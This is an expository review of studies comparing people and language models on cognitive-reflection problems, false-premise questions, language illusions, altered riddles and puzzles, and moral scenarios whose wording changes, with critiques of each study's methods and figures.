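In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tested whether GPT-3 failed because it couldn't do the arithmetic. Their CRT problems differed from those in the table, and they tested no people. GPT-3 passed every knowledge check but made the intuitive error on 86.7% of the CRT problems and 72% of the distorted questions. GPT-4 answered 97% of all 200 items correctly.

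The researchers then removed the misleading part of each type of CRT problem. When they took out the phrase "more than", GPT-3 solved all of the bat-and-ball problems. When they changed one number in the machine problems to break the pattern, it solved 86%. When they took out the word "doubles" or "triples" from the growth problems, it solved 98%.

GPT-3 could therefore do the arithmetic, but its answers alone don't show whether "more than" had any effect on it. In one of the original problems, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. GPT-3 subtracted $40 from $200 and answered that the rice cooker costs $160, which would be correct if the food processor cost $40. If "more than" never had any effect on a model, it would fail nearly every original problem and pass every control. People who make this error are less confident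 than they are on the control, which suggests that the phrase does have some effect on them.

The rice cooker answer is also wrong in a way that people would be more likely to notice. It leaves $40 for the food processor, making it cheaper than the rice cooker when it should cost more. People do better when the intuitive answer is this far off, as with the banana and the bagel. A single answer can't show that GPT-3 was less sensitive than people to such mismatches, but it is a reason to compare error rates across different prices as well as overall.

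The rice cooker problem was new, so GPT-3 had no famous answer to repeat, and its habit of subtracting gave the right result on the controls, where the trick was gone. By contrast, Fascendini and colleagues' nine later models solved only about half of the riddles they were given with the trick removed. With a famous riddle, the answer a model has learned is the clever one, which is wrong without the trick. A better test of this kind of error would be to give newer models the famous bat-and-ball problem without "more than" and count how often they answer five cents, as some of Woike's workers did.

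### What helped GPT-3

In both papers, researchers tried to improve GPT-3's answers without retraining it. The first three rows below come from Hagendorff and Fabi, and the rest from Hagendorff and colleagues. GPT-3's success rates before these attempts differed slightly between the two papers.

| Help | Task | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | CRT | 5.3% | 11.7% |
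| Multiple choice | Distorted questions | 26% | 40% |
| "Let's think step by step" | CRT | 5.3% | 18% |
| "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" | CRT | 5% | 28% |
| Told to check for invalid assumptions | Distorted questions | 18% | 54% |
| 2 worked examples | Machines and widgets | 2% | 92% |
| 7 worked examples | Doubling | 12% | 92% |
| 30 worked examples | Bat and ball | 0% | 78% |
| 10 or more worked examples | Distorted questions | 18% | Over 64% |

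Multiple choice helped only a little, even though one option for each distorted question was to mark it as containing an untrue assumption. Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants also kept making the error when they could object with one click.

The algebra instruction made GPT-3 write out its working every time. Intuitive errors fell from 80% to 29%, but other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%, because the model often chose a bad method or applied it badly. Similarly, many people who learn that the ball doesn't cost ten cents still can't work out the right price.

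Worked examples helped most, but they may have taught the model a shortcut. It can solve a machine problem by repeating the time given in the question, and a doubling problem by subtracting one from the total. The bat-and-ball problems have no rule this simple, and the model needed the most examples to solve them.

Hagendorff and Fabi were more impressed by the gains on distorted questions, because no single rule answers such varied questions. But all of the examples were distorted questions too, so they could have taught GPT-3 to report an error every time. The instruction to check for invalid assumptions could have had the same effect. The researchers would also have needed to count how often GPT-3 reported errors in sound questions to tell whether either kind of help made it better at spotting errors or just more likely to report them.

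### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out some of its reasoning in 97% of its CRT answers, and ChatGPT-4 did so in 85%. Writing out reasoning doesn't fully explain why they did better than GPT-3. When ChatGPT-4 was asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, its success rate fell only from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive errors rose from none to 10%. The same request did not reliably change ChatGPT-3.5's success rate.

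Hagendorff and colleagues doubt that size explains the improvement either, since OpenAI had developed ChatGPT-3.5 from text-davinci-003. They suggest that the ChatGPT models may have seen many similar problems in training, or benefited from more training on human ratings of their answers. The first suggestion is plausible for the CRT, because the worked examples show how quickly even GPT-3 could learn the patterns. It is less convincing for distorted questions, which have little in common with one another.

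GPT-3's trouble with distorted questions may come partly from its training text. Hagendorff and Fabi point out that people seldom respond to a question by challenging it, so the text contains few examples of this. They also suggest that the words in a question make related words more likely in the answer, which resembles the partial-matching explanation of the Moses illusion. If they are right, training a model as an assistant could help by rewarding it for correcting the user. But OpenAI published too little about how it trained its models for outsiders to test any of these explanations.

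Correcting small mistakes isn't always desirable. Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether a model should let some pass to keep a conversation flowing, as people do, or correct them to avoid spreading misinformation. When asked about the Sagrada Família "in Madrid", ChatGPT-4 said that the church was in Barcelona and still answered the question, naming Gaudí as the architect. The human experiments usually made people choose between objecting and answering.

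### Close and distant false words

People are more likely to miss a false word when it is close in meaning to the right one. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) tested whether models show the same pattern. For one trivia question, the models had to name the comic strip in which Snoopy is a black and white dog. The distorted versions replaced "dog" with "cat", which is close in meaning, or "mouse", which is more distant. The researchers told each model to answer the question, or to say "wrong" if it contained an error, and ran every item 1,000 times.

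ChatGPT reported 13% of the close false words and 17% of the distant ones, and it almost never reported an error in the sound versions. People also notice distant false words more often, but ChatGPT's difference was no longer statistically reliable without the items that earlier papers had used as examples. Vicuna, a smaller open model, reported only about 2% of each kind and did not show the human pattern. The paper counts the ChatGPT result as human-like, but a four-point difference that depends on a few published examples is weak support for this.

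The January 2023 version of ChatGPT that Cai and colleagues tested caught fewer than a fifth of the errors, while ChatGPT-3.5 caught 74% in Hagendorff and colleagues' study. The two studies used different questions, model versions and rules for a correct response. Cai and colleagues asked for either an answer or the word "wrong", whereas Hagendorff and colleagues also accepted a reply that corrected the mistake and then answered. ChatGPT's success in the second study therefore doesn't show that it could spot false details in general.

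### Sentences that only seem to make sense

Linguists study similar errors in sentences that seem fine at first but don't make sense, or break a rule of grammar. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested four models on three kinds:

- The comparative illusion: "More people have been to Russia than I have." It sounds acceptable, but it compares a number of people with nothing.
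- The depth-charge illusion: "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." People take this to mean that we should treat every head injury, but it literally means that we should ignore them all.
- The negative polarity illusion: "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear." The word "ever" needs a negative such as "no", but the "no" in this sentence is in the wrong place to allow it.

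The researchers measured the surprisal of each sentence, or of a key word in it, instead of asking the models to judge the sentence. A word's surprisal is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gives the word in its context, so unlikely words have high surprisal. If an illusion affects a model as it affects people, the illusory sentence should have lower surprisal than a plainly bad one.

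BERT and RoBERTa showed this pattern for the comparative illusion, but only when the researchers measured the whole sentence. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not show it on either measure. The models were closer to people on the negative polarity illusion, which depends on sentence structure, than on the other two, which depend more on meaning. No model consistently matched people or consistently followed the sentences' literal meaning.

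In *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, Paape (2026) studied how two of these illusions change with model size, using Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text. Paape gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "No detail is too small to be", and collected its 50 most likely three-token continuations. A literal reader would continue with a word like "noticed", while someone under the depth-charge illusion would choose "missed".

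The negative polarity illusion was weaker in larger models and absent in the largest. The depth-charge illusion was stronger in larger models, though even in the largest it was weaker than in people. Some of the smaller models showed little of it, perhaps because their answers depended only on "too small to be" and not on the word "No". If so, they reached the literal answer without processing the whole sentence, much as the small OpenAI models solved machine problems by repeating a number.

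One theory holds that readers miss these errors because they work out what the writer probably meant and silently correct the sentence. Paape argues that this kind of reasoning may not be needed to explain the illusions in people, because simple next-word predictors show them too and can't plausibly reason about a writer's intentions. Paape also warns that similar errors are not good evidence of a deeper similarity between people and models.

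### False premises in 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 2023 tests on the leading models of 2026. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) instead asks models to write new CRT problems, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. It reports systematic failures when models reflect on their failed attempts and try again.

More of the recent work is about false-premise questions, a broader group than distorted questions because it includes cases where the model doesn't know that the premise is false.

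About a quarter of the questions in CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit, rest on a false assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gave several models 500 of these questions and 500 sound ones, and the models answered both kinds equally fluently. When asked directly whether each question's premise was sound, four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The small Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound.

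Other results vary widely between models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that a model running on the user's own device made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions. The differences it reports imply rates between about 7% and 26% for three comparable small models. The on-device model also wrongly declined to answer one of 150 sound questions (0.7%). Its two error rates give a d′ of about 2, compared with group scores of about 1 to 1.5 for Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants. This suggests that the model could often tell false-premise questions from sound ones but was very reluctant to object. It doesn't show that the model was better than people at telling them apart, because the two studies' questions are too different and the model's false-alarm rate rests on a single question.

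Making a model object to premises more often does harm if it can't judge them well. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of premises makes models worse at answering questions in general.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), reasoning mode raised accuracy by only 2% to 11% on average. Models using it still failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims when the wording strongly presupposed them. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two open models had supported a false claim, and in 57% of them the model expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning. This resembles the lower confidence of people who miss the Moses error, although a model's written doubts may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

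Longer reasoning can make these errors more common. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asked about objects that were missing from a picture but that the model could easily confuse with something in it. Average accuracy across five models fell from 61% to 40% in reasoning mode. The models tended to respond to the false premise with a longer chain of reasoning that built on the premise instead of rejecting it.

A model may be more likely to accept a premise that it can use. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that models adopted unsupported premises that helped to produce an answer, but not equally unsupported ones that didn't. This finding can't easily explain errors on the Moses question, because the name "Moses" contributes nothing to the answer "two". A model that checks only whether it has enough information to answer would not need to check the name.

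## What happens when people and models face the same altered riddles?

Fascendini and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far, giving people and models the same 30 riddles and the same 30 altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, which removed the trick, and models did worse. But most of the people were new to the riddles and the models probably weren't, which alone could explain much of the result.

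### Thirty riddles and their altered twins

The researchers collected popular riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would do. In their version of the cowboy riddle, he arrives on Sunday instead of Friday and stays one night. If he leaves on Sunday, the usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday, but if he leaves on Monday, the days need no explanation.

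Another riddle asks what has branches but no fruit, trunk or leaves. The answer is a bank or a library. The altered version asks what has branches, fruit, a trunk and leaves, and the answer is a tree. In a third riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket, because the last person took the basket too. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left. The two versions of each riddle share a topic and most of their wording, so subject and length can't explain why someone solves one and misses the other.

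Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, giving 5,400 responses. The prompt called the items "word problems", not riddles, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the responses, and its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 responses. The human participants were 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each answered three original riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

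### Opposite results

| | Originals correct | Altered riddles correct | Looked for a trick in originals | Looked for a trick in altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |

Across both kinds of riddle, people got 65.8% right and models got 67.9%, so reporting only the totals would have made their performance look similar.

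A response counts as looking for a trick if it relies on wordplay, a double meaning or some other unusual reading. If looking for a trick is treated as a hit for an original riddle and a false alarm for an altered one, the percentages in the table give a d′ of about 1.5 for people and 0.95 for models. This d′ is a rough measure of how well each group told the two kinds of riddle apart. People took the riddles literally more often than they looked for a trick, but they still distinguished between the two kinds. The models also adjusted to the altered riddles, but on average they still looked for a trick in half of them.

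People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had treated the riddle as having a trick. Of people's errors on the original riddles, 57.6% came from taking the riddle literally, and the rest came from suspecting a trick but not finding one that worked.

The 90.8% figure shows that models answered as if the riddles were tricks, but not that they repeated the canonical answer. If the question is what has branches, fruit, a trunk and leaves, the researchers' marking scheme counts "a bank" the same as a newly invented pun.

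Fascendini and colleagues compare their result with an experiment by the psychologist Tomer Ullman on models that can process images. When Ullman showed these models pictures that looked like famous optical illusions but were not, such as two lines that really did differ in length, the models still reported an illusion.

The models' expectation of a trick may be reasonable, since text that looks like a riddle nearly always has one. The researchers reply that, even so, the models are not checking whether the particular question needs one. This seems right for the tree riddle, where no general expectation about riddles makes "a bank" a fitting answer for something with fruit. The reply is less convincing for the cowboy who leaves on Monday, because the riddle still includes the question of how this is possible, which people seldom ask about something ordinary.

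### Does knowing a riddle make its altered version harder?

The researchers gave the models the first 40% of each original and asked them to continue it. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the real text, and counted scores of 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim.

| Model | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim | Originals correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
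| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro excluded, the three models that recalled the fewest riddles all did better on the altered versions than the five that recalled more. In an analysis of individual riddles, the better a model recalled a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in the recall score multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. With that increase, a model that would otherwise solve half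 the altered riddles would solve about 43%.

This is the study's best evidence that stored answers interfere with solving altered riddles, because it links the errors to particular riddles. But the effect is modest compared with the 34-point difference between the models' scores on the original and altered versions. This may be partly because the test measures how well a model remembers a riddle's wording, not its answer. A riddle can appear on many websites in slightly different words, so a model may know the answer well without being able to recite any one version.

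A model can know the original riddles and still solve the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and did about equally well on the originals, but it solved 86% of the altered riddles, slightly more than the human participants did, while Claude solved 34.6%. Memorisation alone therefore can't explain the errors. Something about how a model uses what it has memorised must also matter, but the experiment doesn't show what.

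### Were people and models on equal terms?

The researchers excluded a human answer if the participant already knew the riddle. This makes sense for testing whether people can solve a riddle, but it also left them almost no chance to make the models' mistake of repeating the original answer. For example, someone who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy whose horse is called Sunday can't repeat that answer from memory when the altered version has him leave on Monday.

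Only eight answers were excluded because participants reported knowing the riddle. That is surprisingly few for such popular riddles, and the paper doesn't explain how participants reported this. But even if more of them did know some of the riddles, they still knew them far less well than a model that can recite the text.

In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much familiarity can matter. They studied *xiehouyu*, two-part Chinese sayings in which the first part is a riddle and the second is its answer. One begins with Confucius moving house. A scholar would have nothing but books to move, and the Chinese word for "book" sounds like the word for "lose", so the saying describes someone who keeps losing. More than 100 native speakers chose the meaning of such sayings from four options and rated how well they knew each saying.

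People chose correctly on punning sayings of this kind 99.0% of the time when the saying was well known, 71.5% when it was little known, and 68.6% when linguistics students had just invented it. The first figure comes from only 12 sayings, and some people may have rated a saying as familiar because its answer came to them easily. Still, people scored about 28 points higher on well-known sayings than on little-known ones. That difference is nearly as large as the models' 34-point lead over people on Fascendini and colleagues' original riddles, so familiarity could plausibly account for most of that lead.

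This doesn't show that familiarity accounts for their disadvantage on the altered versions. The sayings in Hu and colleagues' test were invented, not altered, so no stored answer competed with the right one. The test does help rule out the explanation that Claude Opus 4.6 scored low on the altered riddles because it can't cope with riddles it hasn't seen. It chose the right meaning for 83.9% of the invented sayings, well above the human figure, although it could write out its reasoning and had only four answers to choose from.

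Using obscure riddles would not reliably put models on equal terms with people. Six leading Chinese models averaged 90.6% on the little-known sayings but 67.0% on the invented ones, while people scored about the same on both. Hu and colleagues infer that these models had memorised sayings that few people know. The six American models averaged only about five points lower on the invented sayings, perhaps because their developers trained them on less Chinese text.

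### Riddles with more than one good answer

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only the canonical answer to each original riddle and the literal answer to each altered version. While marking, they found that some riddles had other sensible answers. The cowboy could have ridden in just after midnight on Sunday and left that same morning. The canonical explanation for how three girls share one umbrella without getting wet is that the day is dry, but they might also have a big umbrella.

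The researchers therefore drew up a list of acceptable alternatives and counted these as correct in their main results. The change had the largest effect on people's score on the original riddles, which rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. Their score on the altered riddles rose only from 77.4% to 80.5%. This narrowed the gap between people's two scores, but under either rule people did better on the altered riddles and models did better on the originals.

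The more generous rule also helps models on some altered riddles. In the cowboy riddle, a model gets credit for explaining that a horse called Sunday left on Monday. That answer fits the text but brings in the horse for no reason. So a model can get credit without reading the altered riddle as an ordinary question.

The researchers class the canonical answers to five of the 30 original riddles as literal rather than inventive. One of these riddles asks what looks and acts like a cat but isn't a cat, and the answer is a kitten. A person who takes that riddle literally and gets it wrong has not failed to look for a trick. The 57.6% figure for people's literal errors is therefore harder to interpret than the models' 90.8%, since all the altered riddles have a literal answer.

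### Does reasoning mode help?

Fascendini and colleagues state that no model answered in reasoning mode, but they mention turning it off only for Qwen, whose long responses kept exceeding the time limit. They ran the other eight models on default settings, which could have helped any model whose defaults included hidden reasoning. They also prompted the models for an answer and then a single sentence of explanation, which left little room for visible reasoning. People could take as long as they liked.

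Malek and colleagues did test reasoning models on their 97 logic puzzles and brainteasers and the easy versions of them. OpenAI's o3 did best on the easy versions, solving 74.2% of them compared with 87.6% of the originals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, solved 19.6% of the easy versions and 75.3% of the originals. The reasoning models were more reliable on the easy versions, but all four still did worse on them than on the harder originals, by 13 to 31 points. The scores of the six other models dropped by 29 to 62 points.

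The researchers also read the solutions to see where the errors came from. They found assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions to easy puzzles and in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Some of these solutions still reached the right answer, so counting only final answers would miss the borrowed reasoning. For example, in a puzzle with equal numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, o1 correctly answered that all the chameleons could end up the same colour. But it adapted the original's argument about remainders and never pointed out that the purple and yellow ones could pair off.

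Malek and colleagues also put 64 of the puzzles in a new setting. For these puzzles, the difference in a model's performance on the two easy versions estimates how much the resemblance to the famous puzzle lowers it.

| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
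| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

The new setting raised the nine models' scores by between 5 and 19 points. For o3, five points is about three puzzles, so the effect is uncertain. Resemblance doesn't explain every error, because o1 still missed 41% of the puzzles in the new setting, even though their answers were supposed to be obvious. Either o1 finds some easy puzzles hard for other reasons, or some are less obvious than the researchers intended. These scores shouldn't be compared with the results for all 97 puzzles. The two sets of results can't come from the same marked answers, because o3 missed about 17 of the 64 originals here but only 12 of the full 97.

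Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found lower scores on their 149 altered puzzles. The best model was again o3, which solved 59.7%, while GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Of the puzzles that only one of these two models solved, o3 solved 48 and GPT-4o solved three. The researchers present this as a comparison of "thinking" with "non-thinking", but o3 and GPT-4o are different models, so something other than reasoning mode could also explain the gap. In a similar comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model solved 37 puzzles that the other missed, but missed 25 that the other solved.

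Some models changed the question to fit the standard answer. In a well-known puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each set off in a random direction, and the chance that they collide is three in four. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never meet. One model explicitly reinterpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered three in four. The wording is odd enough that a person might also take it for a misprint, as some of Woike's workers did with the altered bat-and-ball problem.

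Another error is harder to excuse because the model's answer included the altered detail. The original riddle offers a choice of three deadly rooms, and the safest is the one with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed three years to three days. A model still chose the lions, falsely claiming that they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous after three days.

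The researchers also tried a longer prompt, telling five open models not to use memorised solutions, not to assume anything that wasn't in the puzzle, and to reread the question before finishing. Scores rose by 5 to 10 points, a fairly small gain for such specific instructions. This resembles the mixed effect of telling people to be careful with the bat-and-ball problem.

### How well do people do on such puzzles?

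Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models do significantly worse than people on their altered puzzles, but the human evaluators they describe graded the models' answers and did not solve the puzzles themselves. Malek and colleagues call their easy versions obvious by common sense, but the main text of their paper gives no human scores.

People would probably not solve all of these puzzles. In one altered puzzle, a man calls his dog across a river on a hot, rainy day. The man gets soaked, but the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. Even someone who had never heard the original, in which the river is frozen, would hardly find this obvious. Without human scores on such puzzles, we can't tell how many of the models' errors come from remembering the original and how many from the strangeness of the question.

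SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and common-sense problems, does have a human score, of 83.7%, but it comes from just nine people. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, they answered only some of the questions. The best models have nearly matched that score. In November 2025, the highest score listed by SimpleBench was 76.4%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with 41.7% for the older o1-preview. By June 2026, Claude Fable had reached 81.9%. With so few people tested, a gap of about two points is too small to show whether people or the model did better.

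*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, arranged in families of four similar prompts. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but on average they got all four prompts in a family right 85.8% of the time. Much of that drop is expected, since four independent tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Nearly three quarters of the remaining errors involved seeing something in a picture.

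These results suggest that newer models make fewer mistakes on simple questions than the average in Fascendini and colleagues' experiment might imply. But neither test was designed around riddles with the trick removed. A model can learn to expect tricks and do well on SimpleBench while still mistaking plain questions for trick questions.

### A fairer experiment

A fair comparison would need people who know the original riddles by heart. Researchers could teach each participant a random half of the 30 riddles, with their answers, until the participant could give every answer unaided. The participants would wait a few weeks, so that recent practice didn't inflate their errors, and then answer the altered versions of all 30, mixed with some new riddles that do have tricks. Comparing each person's answers on the taught and untaught halves would show how much harder an altered riddle is for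 someone who knows the original.

Models need the opposite treatment, because their training data already includes most popular riddles. Researchers could write new riddles, as Hu and colleagues did with sayings, and test models on the altered versions before the originals appear online. They could also train an open model on half of the new riddles and compare its answers on the two halves, as with people. Testing the models with and without reasoning mode, and adding versions of the riddles in a new setting, would help distinguish errors caused by a misleading memory from errors caused by an inability to solve the problem.

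If people solved about 80% of the altered riddles whether or not they knew the originals, the contrast Fascendini and colleagues found would reflect a real difference in how people and models handle a stored answer. If people who knew the originals solved only about 50%, most of the human advantage over the models would have come from people not knowing the riddles. Woike's bat-and-ball study gives a rough estimate of three in ten, which suggests a result in between, but that estimate comes from a single arithmetic problem and is a poor substitute for the experiment.

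## Do people and models notice when a moral question has changed?

An altered riddle has a correct answer, but many moral questions have no answer that everyone accepts, so researchers can't mark people wrong for approving of government surveillance. They can still test whether people notice when a statement they approved of is changed to its opposite, and whether a model's verdict changes when the facts of a case change.

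### Defending the opposite view

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magician's trick to reverse people's moral opinions without telling them. In a Swedish park, they asked 160 passers-by to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can ever be permissible. The rest rated issues from the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

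The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page behind the board, the slip stuck to the back and came off, exposing the opposite statements underneath. The ratings didn't change, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should forbid the surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should permit it. The researchers then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

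Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including some they mentioned only in the interview afterwards. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters, who judged the explanations without knowing the original answers, agreed unanimously that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants who did notice a reversal usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and hardly anyone suspected that the paper had been altered.

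Indifference doesn't explain the missed reversals well. The researchers left out neutral ratings, and the reversals that people missed had moved their opinions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People caught more reversals of views they had rated strongly, but they still missed 31% of those where they had originally chosen 1 or 9. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than the others.

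Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the first experiment on it, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then had to justify their choice while holding the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, they failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time. People were therefore better at catching reversed moral opinions than swapped faces, though the two tasks are too different to compare closely.

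The result only partly measures whether people notice a changed question. Participants had good reason to trust what they saw, because the mark on the scale was their own and printed statements don't normally change. They also had to explain an existing answer, not judge the new statement afresh. Many might have given a different rating if they had first seen the reversed statement on a blank form. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a conversation in which someone had secretly edited a question the model had already answered, rather than one that starts with an altered dilemma.

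Hall and colleagues also argue that the result counts against the idea that moral opinions rest mainly on gut feelings, with the arguments made up afterwards. If people had a strong gut feeling about surveillance, they say, endorsing the opposite view should have felt wrong. But it may have felt wrong even to people who didn't object. People who miss the error in the Moses question are less confident in their answer even though they don't object, and Hall and colleagues did not measure confidence in the answers people went on to defend.

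### Judging something easier than right and wrong

Other researchers have looked for attribute substitution, the exchange of a hard question for an easier one, in moral judgement. In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses an experiment in which people chose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying. The second reduced this to 1% but added a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first, which nearly doubled their risk of death. They seem to have replaced the question of which air bag was safer with the question of whether an air bag might kill the person it was meant to protect.

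In 2010, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman applied the idea to moral intuitions in general. They argued that people can't directly observe whether an act is wrong and so judge something more accessible, such as how the act makes them feel.

The air bags are a clear example because anyone can add up the two risks. In most moral cases, we can call a judgement a substitution only if we know which question it should have answered, and people often disagree about that. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may be reacting to an unpleasant image, or may have concluded that killing is worse than letting die.

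The theory predicts that readers who judge a dilemma by one prominent feature will overlook any change that leaves that feature in place. A reader who reacts to "religious parents" and "blood transfusion" might recommend overriding the parents without noticing that they had agreed to the treatment. This would closely resemble the error that models make on the altered transfusion case, but whether people make it has to be tested by experiment.

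People's moral judgements also change when the case has not. In studies published in 2012 and 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people well-known moral dilemmas in different orders. One pair of dilemmas was about saving five people from a runaway trolley, either by diverting it towards one person or by pushing someone into its path. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing someone. The order affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

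In the second study, the order of the cases still affected philosophers who knew the trolley problem, had a settled opinion about it or called themselves experts on it. Making participants pause and encouraging them to think about different versions of the case didn't reduce the effect either. Familiarity with a dilemma therefore doesn't guarantee a stable judgement about it.

### One word that changes the act

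In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) compared how people and models responded to small wording changes that altered what someone had done. They were responding to earlier work in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had correlated at 0.95 with people's. Some researchers took this as a sign that models could stand in for human participants, but Schröder and colleagues suspected that the match depended on familiar wording.

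They changed a word or a short phrase in each of 30 scenarios. They recruited 400 Americans online, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each model rated both sets ten times. The table gives the average ratings for five scenarios.

| Act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
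| Cutting off a local elder's beard | "to shame him" to "to shave him" | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" to "rightfully" convicted | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door in front of someone elderly | "neighbor" to "mosquito" | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill animals | "stray cats" to "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
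| Helping a man in a wheelchair | "cross" to "into" a busy intersection | 3.32 to 1.76 | 3.76 to 3.60 |

GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same rating to a campaign for the guilty as to one for the innocent. The researchers summarized such results using the average size of the change in rating and the correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios. A rater who ignored every change would have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation is a bad sign.

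| Rater | Average change in rating | Original and reworded scenarios | Agreement with people, originals | Agreement with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

All the figures except the first column of numbers are correlations. Centaur is a version of Llama trained further on about ten million human responses from 160 psychology experiments to predict how people behave. The extra training made almost no difference here.

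The table's last two columns show that all four models agreed with people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, but agreement fell sharply for every model on the reworded ones. Anyone who tested only the originals would have concluded that the models judged these acts as people do.

Schröder and colleagues attribute this to training, which they argue teaches a model to respond similarly to similar strings of words but doesn't guarantee that it will respond similarly to similar meanings. This fits the shaved elder, but it can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4o-mini was evidently sensitive to some single-word changes and not to others. It raised its rating of the traps by more than two points when the cats became rats. It also changed its rating more than people did in two other scenarios, including one where breaking a wounded fighter's hand became taking it.

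The evidence is also weaker for some models than for others. The difference between people's 0.54 and Llama's 0.80 was not statistically significant after correcting for eight such comparisons, and neither was the difference between people and Centaur. Both models did differ significantly from people in another test, which compared how well a rater's original scores predicted the new ones. With only 30 scenarios, a difference would have to be large to be detected reliably. All four models are small or old by 2026 standards, and no one seems to have published a rerun on current ones.

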